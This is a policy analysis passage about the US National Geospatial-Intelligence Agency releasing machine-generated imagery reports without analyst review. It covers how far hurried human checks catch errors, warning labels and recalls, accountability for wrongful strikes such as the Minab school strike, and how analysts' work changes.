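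A weak check can do harm by making readers less careful. Suppose a command's intelligence staff catch half of the false reports when they know that no analyst has looked, but only a tenth when they believe that one has. If the analyst's hurried check stops 30 percent of the false reports, 63 percent survive both stages, compared with 50 percent if the analyst does no check. The analyst would have to catch more than about 44 percent to do any good. These numbers are invented, but the effect requires only that readers can check for themselves and that they become less careful when they see that someone else has checked. The president can do little checking in either case, so even a weak check by an analyst leaves that reader with fewer false reports.

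The experiments suggest that the critics are right about only some checks. The West Point cadets had seconds to decide and still resisted most of the wrong advice, so a short time limit doesn't by itself make a check ineffective. But they had a clear question, a guide to the three features that distinguished the aircraft, and an answer of their own before they received the machine's. An analyst who sees only a box and a label, with a long queue to clear, has none of these advantages.

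A quick look can be enough to catch obvious errors. Cannaday and colleagues describe a 42-minute review of possible missile sites in which people spent about 1.2 seconds on each place. This made the search 81 times faster than one by eye, and the study still found two newer sites. A missile site has a distinctive layout of pads and roads, so anyone who knows it can dismiss a quarry or a roundabout at once. Such a quick look would not be enough to tell a real launcher from a good decoy, or to notice that the software had matched the right boxes to the wrong base.

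Rules that hold back surprising counts also catch some gross errors, but someone has to think of each rule beforehand, while a person can notice an absurd result that nobody expected. When NGA stops checking each item, it permanently loses protection, mainly against errors that are obvious to a person but that no rule covers.

Even a weak check can supply corrections for training, but these help only if the analyst really looks at the image. If an officer clicked "accept" on a false launcher and the agency used his clicks as labels, the next model would be trained to treat that false launcher as real. Rejections are more trustworthy than acceptances, since people seldom reject a machine's detection by reflex. Three hundred images that analysts label carefully without seeing the machine's answer may well be more useful for training and measurement than 30,000 hurried clicks.

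Having someone who can object is also valuable, but it does not guarantee that mistakes will be prevented. Horowitz and Kahn recall that in 2003 faults in the automated tracking and identification of the US Patriot air-defence system contributed to two accidents that killed three people. The crews could have intervened, but established practice was to follow the automated settings. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it. A person helps only if they have the time, information and standing to disagree, and if their judgement on the disputed point is better than the machine's.

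NGA could test its checks with little effort by slipping known false detections into its analysts' queues and removing them before release. Airport security managers do something similar when they insert pictures of imaginary weapons into X-ray images of real bags to test screeners. With 100 false detections, the agency could estimate the share that analysts catch to within about nine percentage points. The test should include both obvious mistakes and convincing decoys, along with some real launchers that have low confidence scores, to see how often analysts reject those. If analysts stop most of the false items and keep most of the real ones, dropping the check would expose readers to many more errors. If they let nearly everything through, readers are already getting what amounts to unreviewed reports, and the analysts would do more good by carefully examining a random sample.

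## Labelling a report and correcting it after release

When nobody reviews a report before release, its readers depend on a warning label and on NGA's ability to withdraw the report if it proves wrong. NGA has partly described its label but has published almost nothing about how it would withdraw a machine-generated report.

### What NGA has disclosed about its label

NGA's template includes the words "machine-generated GEOINT" and a matrix that software fills in to show whether image exploitation or product dissemination was automatic. The agency's spokesperson told Breaking Defense that this lets readers quickly understand what part machines played. Because the template is still secret, outsiders don't know whether it includes an error rate, the model's name or a contact for questions.

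A label that software fills in is only as accurate as the records behind it. An analyst who accepts a detection in two seconds may leave the same log entry as one who studies the image for an hour, and both reports could appear in the matrix as a person's work. NGA hasn't explained how much human work it takes for exploitation to stop counting as machine-generated.

The label also doesn't show when automation began. In the *Whitworth transcript* (2024), the director said that NGA had used computer vision for decades and that it "sometimes renders automatic findings and text". Some of that text may have reached readers unlabelled, or it may all have gone to analysts first.

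When Whitworth described the label, a rule for all US intelligence agencies already required something similar. Directive 505, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), has required agencies since January 2025 to tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive. Agencies can omit the notice for operational or security reasons, so a missing label doesn't prove that an analyst was involved.

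The future of that rule is uncertain. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded the Biden administration's memorandum on AI in national security and its "associated guidance". Directive 505 was partly meant to advance the Biden memorandum. The new memorandum orders agencies to update their policies but does not require them to label AI-produced intelligence. ODNI's archived list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still includes Directive 505, under a notice that the policies are being reviewed. NGA may no longer be required to use its label, though it can keep it whatever happens to the directive.

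### Why the two entries in the matrix differ

The two entries allow four combinations, which carry different risks for the reader.

| Who interpreted the image | Who sent the report | Main risk added by automation |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Analyst | None |
| Analyst | Software | The wrong reader, an old version or a lost caveat |
| Software | Analyst | False content that looks approved because a person sent it |
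| Software | Software | False content that nobody had a chance to stop |

Automatic exploitation can misidentify a fuel truck as a launcher. In the worked example with 200 launchers, about 35 percent of unreviewed reports were false, compared with about 10 percent after a strict check. Automatic sending doesn't introduce this kind of error, but it can do other harm, for instance by releasing a secret to an ally who shouldn't have it.

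Readers who notice only the words "machine-generated GEOINT" will miss this difference. Suppose 900 of every 1,000 labelled reports contain an analyst's interpretation and 10 percent of those are wrong, while software interpreted the other 100 and 35 percent of those are wrong. A commander who learns from experience to expect the overall error rate, 12.5 percent, will underestimate the error rate of the fully automatic reports by nearly two-thirds. NGA could avoid this by using the headline only for reports whose content no person has checked, and noting in smaller type when a report was sent automatically.

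### Comparison with the analytic standards

The intelligence agencies' main rules for writing analysis are in Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which has since had only technical amendments. The rules require analysts to describe the quality of their sources and methods, explain their uncertainty, and separate evidence from assumptions and judgements. Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, sets out how to cite sources. Its current version dates from January 2015, according to the Federation of American Scientists' list *Intelligence Community Directives*.

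It isn't clear that either directive covers a machine-made count. Directive 203 applies to "analytic products" and assigns most of its duties to analysts. Directive 206 covers only types of product that the agencies designate, and only assessments based mainly on intelligence reports, diplomatic reports or public information. A count from a satellite image is not such an assessment. The directive's glossary defines a disseminated analytic product as one that the agency has "reviewed or validated". An unreviewed report meets that definition only if accrediting the model amounts to validating everything it produces. ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017) extends the sourcing rules to all analytic products, but NGA would still have to decide whether the count is one.

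A bill before the Senate, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), would write most of Directive 203 into law, but only for products that combine several types of intelligence. It would also require those products to include a section explaining their sources and uncertainty, unless they are shorter than 300 words or written for the President's Daily Brief. The law would therefore not cover an aircraft count on its own, and a summary of under 300 words that included the count would not need the section.

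The standards are a good test of the label even if NGA is free to ignore them for these products. Directive 203 defines "likely" as 55 to 80 percent, "very likely" as 80 to 95 percent and "very unlikely" as 5 to 20 percent. With 200 launchers in the search area, a report from the detector in the worked example is correct 65 percent of the time, so it should call the object a likely launcher. With only 20 launchers, a report is correct 15 percent of the time, so it should say the object is very unlikely to be a launcher, and few readers would want such a report.

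Reports that count several objects need more care. If each detection has an 88 percent chance of being correct and the errors are independent, the chance that all six detections are correct is only 46 percent, which the directive calls "roughly even chance." The chance that at least five are correct is 84 percent. A report that says "six launchers are present" therefore overstates the evidence. It could accurately say "very likely at least five launchers."

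The word "confidence" could also mislead readers. In Directive 203 it describes how much an analyst trusts the basis for a judgement, and the directive forbids putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence. A detector's confidence score is neither, but if NGA printed "confidence 0.92", some readers would take it for a 92 percent probability and others for an analyst's high confidence.

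A machine-generated report can use fixed sentences to separate evidence from judgement. "The model marked six objects as launchers" describes the evidence, while "six launchers are at the base" is a judgement. "The unit has not deployed" is a further judgement that assumes the launchers belong to that unit. Under Directive 203, recurring products should also note changes in their judgements. For a daily count, NGA should note any change of model as well.

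### A more useful label

The mock-up below shows what a label could add. It is illustrative, and all its entries are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | Very likely at least five launchers at Base A; others may be hidden |
| Interpretation | Software only; no analyst has examined this image |
| Sending | Software |
| Image | Optical, 12 January, 10:40 local time; snow; 70% of the base visible |
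| Precision in snow at known bases | 88% (84–92%), from 300 checked detections |
| Recall in snow at known bases | 60% |
| Sources | One image; detection 4417, also shown in the Maven Smart System |
| Model | Version 7.2, in use since 3 January |
| Permitted use | Tracking forces; a person must check before any use in targeting |
| Use until | 13 January, 10:40 |
| Report an error | Duty desk, quoting the report number |

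A president needs only the first two lines, and staff can click through to the rest. NGA should already have some of the figures. GovCIO Media's *NGA Goes Big on Data Labeling Amid AI Development* quotes Whitworth as saying that the accreditation pilot would set common standards for accuracy, precision and location errors. But NGA can't simply copy accreditation figures onto the label, because precision depends on how common the object is in the area searched. The label's figures have to come from checks of released reports about the same object in similar terrain and weather.

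The expiry time matters because a correct report can become dangerous as it ages. According to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, at least 175 people died on the first day of the American air war against Iran in a strike on a school next to a Revolutionary Guard base, reportedly because of out-of-date intelligence. The article doesn't mention a machine-generated report, but old information can mislead readers whether a person or a machine produced it.

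Two of the experiments on human checking offer partial evidence on whether readers would use such figures well. In one, the Israeli image analysts marked fewer real targets when most of the machine's boxes were wrong. Every analyst knew the precision figure, so the experiment can't separate the effect of knowing it from the effect of seeing the boxes. Still, the result suggests that a low precision figure could lead readers to dismiss true reports along with false ones.

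The West Point cadets deferred more to aids that the researchers described as extensively tested, which is a reason not to print "accredited" on the label. A precision figure for the actual conditions is safer than a general endorsement.

Neither experiment compared labelled with unlabelled intelligence reports, so neither shows that the words "machine-generated" make readers more careful. NGA could test this by giving command staffs the same reports, some of them false, under different labels. The test would measure how much more often staff rely on true reports than on false ones, because a label that made them distrust every report would prevent some mistakes but also lead them to disregard accurate ones. For readers who have no image to check, a label can at best shift their trust towards the types of report that are usually right.

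### Inside the Maven Smart System

A label helps only if it stays with the information. Commanders now get much of what they read through the Maven Smart System, which can combine, summarise and forward it. CSIS describes a March 2026 blog post in which Palantir showed detections from an outside AI system entering the Smart System, where language-model assistants could answer questions about them. In another example, an assistant turned drone detections into recommendations. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that the system can sift large libraries of intelligence reports and draft summaries. It can also automatically send releasable products to allies.

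None of these accounts mentions NGA's label, so what happens to it has to be inferred, and much depends on how NGA attaches it. Software that copies the text will leave the label behind if it is only a border drawn around a page. If the label is also a data field, it can stay with the report if the receiving software reads and displays the field.

Summaries are the greater danger because they can obscure which claims went unreviewed. Suppose a language model reads 30 reports, one of them an unreviewed count of launchers, and writes that "six launchers remain at the base". Directive 505 would require a notice that AI had produced the summary, but readers wouldn't learn from it that the count was unreviewed, and they might assume that the model had summarised analysts' work. To prevent this, the sentence would have to be marked as unreviewed and linked to the original report.

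Copies for allies can lose information too, because Directive 206 allows agencies to modify or remove sourcing from versions with a lower classification. This protects secrets, but the fact that no analyst examined an image is seldom secret, and NGA could require it to stay in those versions.

Some tools for keeping the label attached already exist. Directive 505 requires agencies to keep AI outputs traceable to their inputs as far as practicable. ODNI's *Source Citations* defines a machine-readable format meant to make it easier to trace collected information to analysts' conclusions. Federal News Network reported on a December 2024 standard for citing commercial information, including services powered by AI. NGA would still need to make sure that its model's version and the reviewer's involvement have their own fields. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence evidently doesn't regard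 the problem as solved, because its bill would order a study of whether agencies should identify AI-generated intelligence and how to preserve that identification as the intelligence is used.

### When one detection looks like two

Losing the label can also make a single observation look like several. An NGA detection might appear as a box on a commander's map, and software might turn the same detection into a report. A language model could then include the report in a summary, and an officer at another command could cite the summary. The commander would then have four items that agree but all come from the same detection.

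In the worked example, the odds that a patch held a launcher were 1 to 49 before any report. The detector is 90 times as likely to report a launcher where there is one as where there isn't, so one report raises the odds to 90 to 49, or a probability of 65 percent. A reader who treats a second report as independent multiplies the odds by 90 again and gets 99.4 percent. But if both reports come from the same detection, the second adds no evidence and the probability is still 65 percent.

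This would defeat Whitworth's safeguard for targeting, which was to look for several overlapping sources. No published account describes it happening with an NGA report in the Smart System, but the documented features make it possible. Directive 206 partly addresses the problem by calling for analysts to cite the most original source and explain which sources meaningfully corroborate one another. For machine-generated reports, NGA could give each detection a permanent number and have the Smart System group every item that carries it, so that the commander would see one observation mentioned four times.

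Grouping by detection number identifies copies of the same detection, but not repeated mistakes by the model. Two satellite passes an hour apart produce two images with separate detection numbers, and the model can label the same inflatable launcher as real in both. The screen should therefore also show whether the sources used different sensors and whether any person has examined them. A drone crew's close view of the launcher is much better confirmation than a second run of the same detector.

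### Recalling a faulty report

US intelligence agencies already have detailed rules for withdrawing reports. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Standards and Procedures for Revised or Recalled Intelligence Products* (2020) distinguishes a revision, which changes a product, from a recall, which withdraws it. An agency issues a "substantive recall" when there are significant concerns about a product's accuracy, source or judgements. It must tell everyone who received the original why it recalled the product, what they should do and whom to contact. It must also be able to quickly find its own products that repeat or rely on the recalled one, and warn their readers. ODNI planned a shared database where readers could check whether an agency had revised or recalled a product.

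Suppose analysts auditing a sample discover that version 7.2 of the model mistakes snow-covered trucks for launchers. They first need to find every report that version 7.2 generated about a snowy site, which they can do only if NGA stored the model version, the image and the conditions with each report. If the search finds 40 reports, each with 25 recipients, the agency would have to deliver 1,000 notices, because the rules require a separate notice for each recalled product. Software can send them in seconds, but a commander who receives 40 may ignore them all. One covering message listing the affected sites would be easier to act on.

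NGA also has to decide whether to recall all 40 reports at once. If 65 percent are correct, a full recall withdraws 26 correct reports to remove 14 false ones. Checking each report first would keep the correct ones available, but readers could still rely on the false ones in the meantime. Because a substantive recall requires only significant concerns about accuracy, NGA could withdraw the whole batch immediately and reissue the correct reports once analysts had confirmed them. Immediate withdrawal is the better choice if anyone might use the reports in targeting.

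Corrections need to go out quickly. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in a talk reported by Defense One that commanders who once waited hours for new satellite images now get them within minutes, along with detections. He has also said that the Smart System supported strikes on 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, or about 340 a day. At that pace, a correction sent the next morning may come after the strike. The Smart System would need to remove or cross out the incorrect item on the map immediately and alert anyone who had opened it, added it to a target list or forwarded it. NGA would need the Pentagon's digital office to help with this.

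Readers are often the first to learn of an error, such as when a patrol finds a farm truck where the report placed a launcher. ODNI's Directive 505 requires agencies to tell users how to give feedback on AI and to respond when the AI performs unexpectedly. It also provides for a central register of the agencies' models. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, summarises a December 2025 statute that requires intelligence agencies to track how their AI systems perform. Readers' complaints can start an investigation but can't replace random audits.

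The table compares what a correction needs with what NGA has made public.

| Needed for a correction | What the rules require | What NGA has disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and input for each report | Registered models; outputs traceable as far as practicable | Software fills in the label from information in the product, but NGA hasn't specified which |
| A list of recipients | Notice to everyone who received the original | No list or method for these reports |
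| A recall notice | Fixed terms, a reason, an action and a contact | No example, and no number of recalls |
| A way for readers to report errors | Instructions for giving feedback | Whitworth wanted readers to be able to ask questions, but NGA has named no contact |

NGA may have all four on its classified networks. It could show that they work, without revealing secrets, by publishing how many machine-generated reports it recalled in a year and how long the typical notice took to reach every recipient. Zero recalls could mean either that the reports were accurate or that nobody was looking for errors, so NGA should also publish how many reports its analysts audited.

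NGA uses its past reporting to train commercial models. If a false report stays in that training data without its recall notice, a future model may learn from it. The agency therefore needs to remove recalled reports from its training data as well as withdraw them from readers.

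## Who answers for a report nobody reviewed

Katrina Manson recounts in *Wired* that Whitworth once asked who would have to face Congress after a "bad drop", a strike that hits the wrong thing. Investigators know whom to ask first if an analyst wrote the report behind the strike, but if nobody reviewed it, they have to work back through the people who built the software, approved it, let it send reports or acted on the report.

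### From a snowy image to a strike

In an invented case, a satellite photographs a military base and the village beside it after heavy snow in January. NGA's detector misidentifies a snow-covered gritting lorry in the village depot as a missile launcher. Software writes a sentence giving the location, adds the label and sends the report to a combatant command at 4:10 a.m. A targeting officer puts the location on the day's list, the commander approves it, and at 9 a.m. a missile kills five road workers.

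| | What they could have known | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The training images included few snowy scenes | Test the model in snow and report the result |
| Accrediting official | The test results had no separate figures for snow | Limit the approval to clear conditions |
| Manager who approved automatic release | Some false reports would go out, and roughly how many | Hold snowy images for an analyst and bar use in targeting |
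| Agency director | Whether anyone was auditing released reports | Require audits and give someone the power to stop the product |
| Commander | No analyst had looked, and there were hours to spare | Ask for a second look from an analyst or a drone |

Only the commander and his staff could have known about this particular report before the strike. The others could have known only the software's error rate, but they could have known it quite well. If the product sends 5,000 reports a year and 2 percent are false, the manager who approves it should expect about 100 false reports a year. The commander sees one report that, as far as he can tell, has a 98 percent chance of being right, so he might reasonably be surprised if it is false.

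The developer's share of the responsibility depends on how open it was with NGA about the detector's limits. If it tested the detector in snow and told NGA that it did badly there, the developer has less to answer for, and the accrediting official would have to explain why the approval didn't exclude snow. But that official may have approved the detector on the understanding that an analyst would check its output, in which case the manager who removed the analyst has more to explain.

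The commander's share of the responsibility depends on how much time he had and what information reached him. He had nearly five hours, enough for someone to look at the photograph. If the launcher had been real and about to fire, waiting could also have led to deaths. A staff officer probably read the report first. If the label disappeared when the officer copied the location onto the target list, the commander may have assumed that an analyst had confirmed it.

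### If an analyst had confirmed it

If a named analyst had accepted the detection before release, investigators could ask her what she saw, whether she opened an older image and whether she knew about the depot. She could also have stopped this particular error, whereas the manager could only have reduced the number of errors like it. The commander would have had better grounds for trusting the report.

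Her name on the record doesn't clear anyone else of responsibility. If she studied the image for ten minutes and made a mistake that most experts would have made, the weak point is still the evidence. If she clicked "accept" after two seconds with hundreds of items waiting, whoever set her workload is at least as responsible as she is. A signature can make an inquiry worse if investigators stop at the analyst because she is the easiest person to find.

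### What the AI rules cover

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is the best-known US rule on military autonomy, but it governs autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, and an intelligence report is not a weapon system. The missile in the invented case could comply fully with the directive and still kill the road workers, because it would hit the place its crew had chosen. The directive might apply if software sent detections directly to a weapon that then selected its own target, since the detector would arguably be part of the weapon.

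The directive dates from 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and the Pentagon revised it in January 2023. President Trump's memorandum NSPM-11 ordered another revision on 5 June 2026. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, and required yearly reviews after that, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Senator Ruben Gallego's office quoted the memorandum as aiming to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would limit the risks if the revision shortened testing or reduced human judgement over the use of force. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, and it is unclear whether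 the Pentagon has issued it since.

The department's five AI principles, adopted in 2020, fit better because they cover AI of every kind, in and out of combat. They make personnel responsible for developing, deploying and using AI with appropriate judgement and care, and they call for systems that people can trace and switch off. But everyone in the table except perhaps the developer counts as "personnel", so the principles don't settle which of them answers for a false report.

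Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy puts speed first and sets up a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. NGA's accreditation scheme appears to be set by policy, so the board may be able to waive it.

If Directive 505 still applies after NSPM-11, its requirements for labels and traceable outputs at intelligence agencies would help investigators find the faulty model. None of the published rules appears to name the official who answers for a false report that NGA sends out without review.

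### Who has to confirm the target

The law of war is clearer, and it applies in the same way whether a person or a machine wrote the report. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* starts from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. What is feasible depends on the time and resources available. The United States hasn't joined the protocol, but the article treats the duty to verify as binding customary law. Under Article 52, attackers must presume that an object normally used for civilian purposes, such as a school, is civilian if they are in doubt.

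The duty falls on the command, because sending a report is neither planning an attack nor deciding on one. According to the same analysis, US doctrine as of March 2026 required targeting officers to review intelligence from all sources rather than just accept a label from a database. They share the responsibility with the command's lawyers and the commander who approves the strike, even when another agency supplied the information.

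In the depot case, the targeting officer has to establish from current evidence that the object is a launcher, and the commander has to decide whether that evidence is good enough. If neither can interpret the photograph, they can ask NGA staff at the command. The lawyer is a weaker safeguard than the doctrine may suggest. A missile launcher is a lawful target, so a lawyer who accepts the report's description will find nothing wrong. Just Security makes a similar point about legal reviews that rest on outdated data. The target file should therefore name a person who has examined the image, as well as the commander who approved the strike.

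Some lawyers would extend the duty further. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* argues that a military using AI to support targeting must also take precautions to ensure that the system is accurate and reliable. On this view, a commander couldn't rely on a detector in snow without evidence of how well it works there. This is a proposed interpretation of the law, not yet an accepted rule.

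Punishing someone for a wrong strike is harder than showing that the strike was wrong. A war crime generally requires intent and knowledge, which are missing if everyone believed the lorry was a launcher. Just Security calls dereliction of duty, under Article 92 of the US military's criminal code, a more realistic charge. A prosecutor would have to show that the accused had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and negligently or wilfully failed to carry it out.

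According to Just Security, that charge applies only to uniformed personnel. Of the people in the table, it could be brought against the commander, the targeting officer or a director who is a serving general, but not against a civilian manager at NGA or an engineer at the company that built the detector. A prosecutor would also have to show that somebody neglected a duty, which would be hard if NGA never required anyone to hold back snowy images or audit released reports.

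### What investigators have reconstructed at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American air war against Iran, a strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counted at least 157 deaths, including 123 children. Some earlier reports gave totals of 175 or more. No authoritative source has attributed the strike to a machine-generated report from NGA or to an error by AI. But investigators have had to trace an old mistake through several organisations, as they would after a false machine-generated report.

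Most of what is known comes from journalists and their unnamed sources, because the Pentagon has not published its findings. The building once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Satellite images show that between 2013 and 2016 it was fenced off from the base and given three public entrances and a sports field. According to Just Security, the Defense Intelligence Agency's target data still listed it as part of the base, and officers at Central Command used that data to set coordinates without checking it against current imagery.

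In a U.S. Senate letter (2026), 25 senators cited press reports that an analyst had noted in 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school. The analyst entered the remark in a digital tool that wasn't connected to the official targeting database. Others reviewed the site several times in later years, but nobody updated the database. CNN reporter Zachary Cohen reported in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed warnings that intelligence on potential targets was badly out of date. Two of his sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war.

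AI's role in the strike is less certain. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was an unlikely cause and human error a likely one. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* agreed. Central Command declined to comment for The Philadelphia Inquirer's (2026) account of the strike, which raised the question of whether AI was involved. Just Security wrote that investigators were examining whether AI-assisted tools had repeated the old classification or failed to flag it.

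The military used AI heavily in the campaign. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that the language model Claude, working inside the Maven Smart System, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. That is not evidence that Claude suggested the school. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that asking only whether AI misidentified the building is too narrow, because AI can also amplify existing faults. The public evidence points to old data and human decisions, but does not settle whether software contributed to the error.

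Within a week, two stages of the usual damage assessment had indicated that the United States was responsible, according to Cohen. The third stage, in which Defense Intelligence Agency analysts normally review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence, had not begun by early July. One official told CNN that an independent investigation was meant to replace it, but another source said both could have gone ahead together.

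A general from outside Central Command ran that investigation and submitted an initial report in April, and the command held on to it. The Associated Press (2026) found there was still no final accounting after more than 120 days. In mid-October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to withhold the findings until after the November elections.

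Part of this work would be easier with an unreviewed machine-generated report. If NGA had stored the image, the threshold and the model version, investigators could rerun the same software and see whether it repeated the mistake. They can't do that with an analyst's memory of a decision made seven years ago. But they would still need written reasons and interviews to learn why a manager let the detector operate in snow, or why a commander went ahead despite a warning. In the Minab case, Cohen's sources said Central Command had restricted the interview material to a handful of officers.

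The 2019 note is evidence both for and against human review. It existed only because an analyst looked at the site, but it made no difference because it never reached the database that mattered. Semafor points out that people working from outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new images, which would have revealed new walls and a separate entrance. Software can make that comparison each time a satellite passes and alert an analyst to the change. Such an alert is one of the safer things to send out unreviewed, though commanders who bypassed other warnings might have bypassed this one too.

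### Commander, reader or approver

Whitworth held that accountability stays with the commander. A commander who sees a label saying that no analyst has reviewed a report, and strikes anyway, has accepted a known risk. The reporting on Minab partly supports this view. If commanders did bypass warnings about old data, investigators can examine specific decisions, which they could not do if nobody had been warned.

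But the same warnings didn't save the school. A warning is fair to the commander only if he has time to act on it and someone to ask. At the pace of the Iran campaign, about 340 targets a day, a headquarters working around the clock had just over four minutes per target. The report may also reach him as part of a plan. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the Maven Smart System identified which unit was best placed to strike a target and proposed how to attack it. A commander who doubts the original report then has to delay the whole plan.

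Critics can therefore argue that NGA saves its analysts' time by passing the risk to people who can't inspect the evidence. The Prindle Institute (2026), an ethics centre, makes a related argument about Minab. Philosophers speak of an accountability gap when an autonomous weapon kills someone whom no particular person chose to target. The institute argues that such gaps vary in size, and that a smaller one already exists when AI presents possible targets to people.

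Commanders have long relied on evidence they couldn't inspect, such as the word of a secret agent. But an officer had normally assessed the agent and could answer the commander's questions. When a commander asks about an unreviewed report, nobody at NGA has looked at the image. The agency could largely solve this problem by promising that an analyst will examine any image on request within, say, 20 minutes. That would help a command with a competent staff more than it would help a president who doesn't know there is anything to ask.

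Another answer is to hold whoever approves the system responsible. The manager who decides whether a product can go out unreviewed makes that decision once, with test results to read and weeks to think. If someone dies, investigators can judge whether it was reasonable far more easily than they can judge an analyst's decision on one of hundreds of detections in a shift, because nobody can later reconstruct how the analyst made it.

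This works only if whoever approves a product takes responsibility for it. If six offices sign the approval, each can say it relied on the others. Approvals also remain in force after the people who gave them leave. If a product that Whitworth had approved caused a bad drop in 2026, his successor would have had to explain it to Congress. A harder problem is that a manager may reasonably accept 100 false reports a year for better coverage, and one of those reports may lead to five deaths. Everyone can then have acted reasonably, even though the agency could have predicted in general terms that such deaths would occur. Drug regulators accept similar trade-offs but publish the evidence, whereas the road workers' families would probably never learn that the approval existed.

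It would be best for the official who approves a product for release without review to answer for releasing its reports, and for the commander who acts on a report to answer for that action. These are separate decisions, so NGA and the Pentagon can hold both people responsible. A one-page approval could name the official, the product and model version, the places and weather conditions covered, the permitted readers and uses, and the expected number of false reports a year. It would lapse whenever the model or the official changed.

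Such a page would make the depot case much easier to sort out. If the approval excluded snow, whoever ran the software that morning has to explain why they used it. If it covered snow without any tests in snow, the official who signed it has to explain why. If it barred use in targeting and the report carried that limit, the main failure was at the command. NGA has not published an approval of this kind or said who gives one.

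### Congress and the inspectors general

In his question, Whitworth assumed that somebody would face Congress. After Minab, Congress struggled to get even the written findings. The 25 senators asked for the complete investigation, a version fit for publication, a plan to prevent a repeat and a briefing, all by 20 July. On 24 July, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) asked how analysts can report doubts about a target, how the department reviews a target after someone raises a doubt, and who still had to sign off on the report.

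Kaine's first question would be harder to answer for an unreviewed report, because no analyst sees it in time to have doubts. The people best placed to object are the readers and the analysts who audit reports after release. NGA would need to give both groups a way to get an item blocked in the targeting database, instead of only having their remarks noted somewhere else, as the 2019 remark was.

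An agency can also suffer for finding its own side's mistakes. In 2025, the Defense Intelligence Agency's assessment of American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites contradicted the president's claim that they had "obliterated" Iran's capabilities. Cohen reports that the assessment angered Hegseth and the White House, and that the agency's director later lost his job. NGA's leaders would have a similar reason to soften the findings if an audit linked one of their unreviewed reports to a wrongful strike.

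That is a reason for the inspectors general, who are more independent of NGA's leaders, to check the audits. Their classified evaluation of Maven may barely cover machine-generated reports, so a new review could sample those reports. It could find out who approved each product and whether the software stayed within the approved limits, and count how many reports NGA had recalled. The inspectors general could publish the totals without revealing a target or a sensor.

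New legislation may not fill the gap. A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in July, according to the headline of the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Any rule that covers only weapons will not apply to NGA's reports, just as Directive 3000.09 does not. The intelligence committees can already ask NGA for a list of its machine-generated products, with the name of the official who approved each one and the error rate that official accepted.

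## What imagery analysts do once they stop confirming each item

Issuing reports without review is safe only if NGA still has people who can read an image well. They have to audit the reports, answer a commander who wants a second look, and write the reports by hand if the agency stops the software. Analysts who no longer confirm each item have more time for this work, but they lose some of the daily practice that taught them to do it.

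In much of NGA's work, analysts still confirm each item. Bredenkamp (2026), in *LTG Bredenkamp Witness Statement*, told a House subcommittee that analysts use automatic detections to "rapidly triage, exploit and disseminate intelligence". In March 2026, the agency asked companies for software to map buildings and roads, with confidence measures to help analysts validate and correct the results, according to Defence Blog's *U.S. NGA moves to replace manual geospatial analysis with AI*.

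### A working day before and after

The hope of freeing analysts from routine work predates machine-generated reports. In 2018 Susan Kalweit, then NGA's director of analysis, said analysts might spend as much as half their time on familiar activities in places where everyone was already looking. Lopez, in *Artificial Intelligence Can Free Imagery Analysts to Focus More on the Unknown*, reports that they spent less than 10 percent of their time on unfamiliar activities in unfamiliar places. Kalweit considered that work the best use of a human brain. These were rough estimates from a panel discussion, and NGA doesn't appear to have published newer ones.

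The table shows a hypothetical eight-hour day for an analyst who follows several airfields and a missile brigade. The "before" column fits Kalweit's estimates. In the "after" column, software counts the aircraft and sends the counts without review.

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Handover from the night shift | 30 min | 30 min |
| Confirming 450 detections at familiar airfields | 2 h 30 min | None |
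| Writing six aircraft counts | 1 h 30 min | None |
| Investigating two counts that the software held back | None | 1 h |
| Reading 20 randomly chosen images for an audit | None | 1 h |
| Labelling ten difficult images | None | 30 min |
| Reviewing detection thresholds with developers | None | 30 min |
| Answering a command's questions | 1 h | 1 h |
| Judging what the missile brigade is preparing to do | 2 h | 2 h |
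| Searching unfamiliar places | 30 min | 1 h 30 min |

Automation frees four hours of this analyst's day, but she spends three of them looking after the software. The remaining hour still triples her time for unfamiliar places. She keeps a larger share of the freed time if the software covers more airfields, because the audit sample barely has to grow. But the number of held counts grows with the number of airfields, so a rule that holds back too many could use up all the time saved.

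### What the new tasks require

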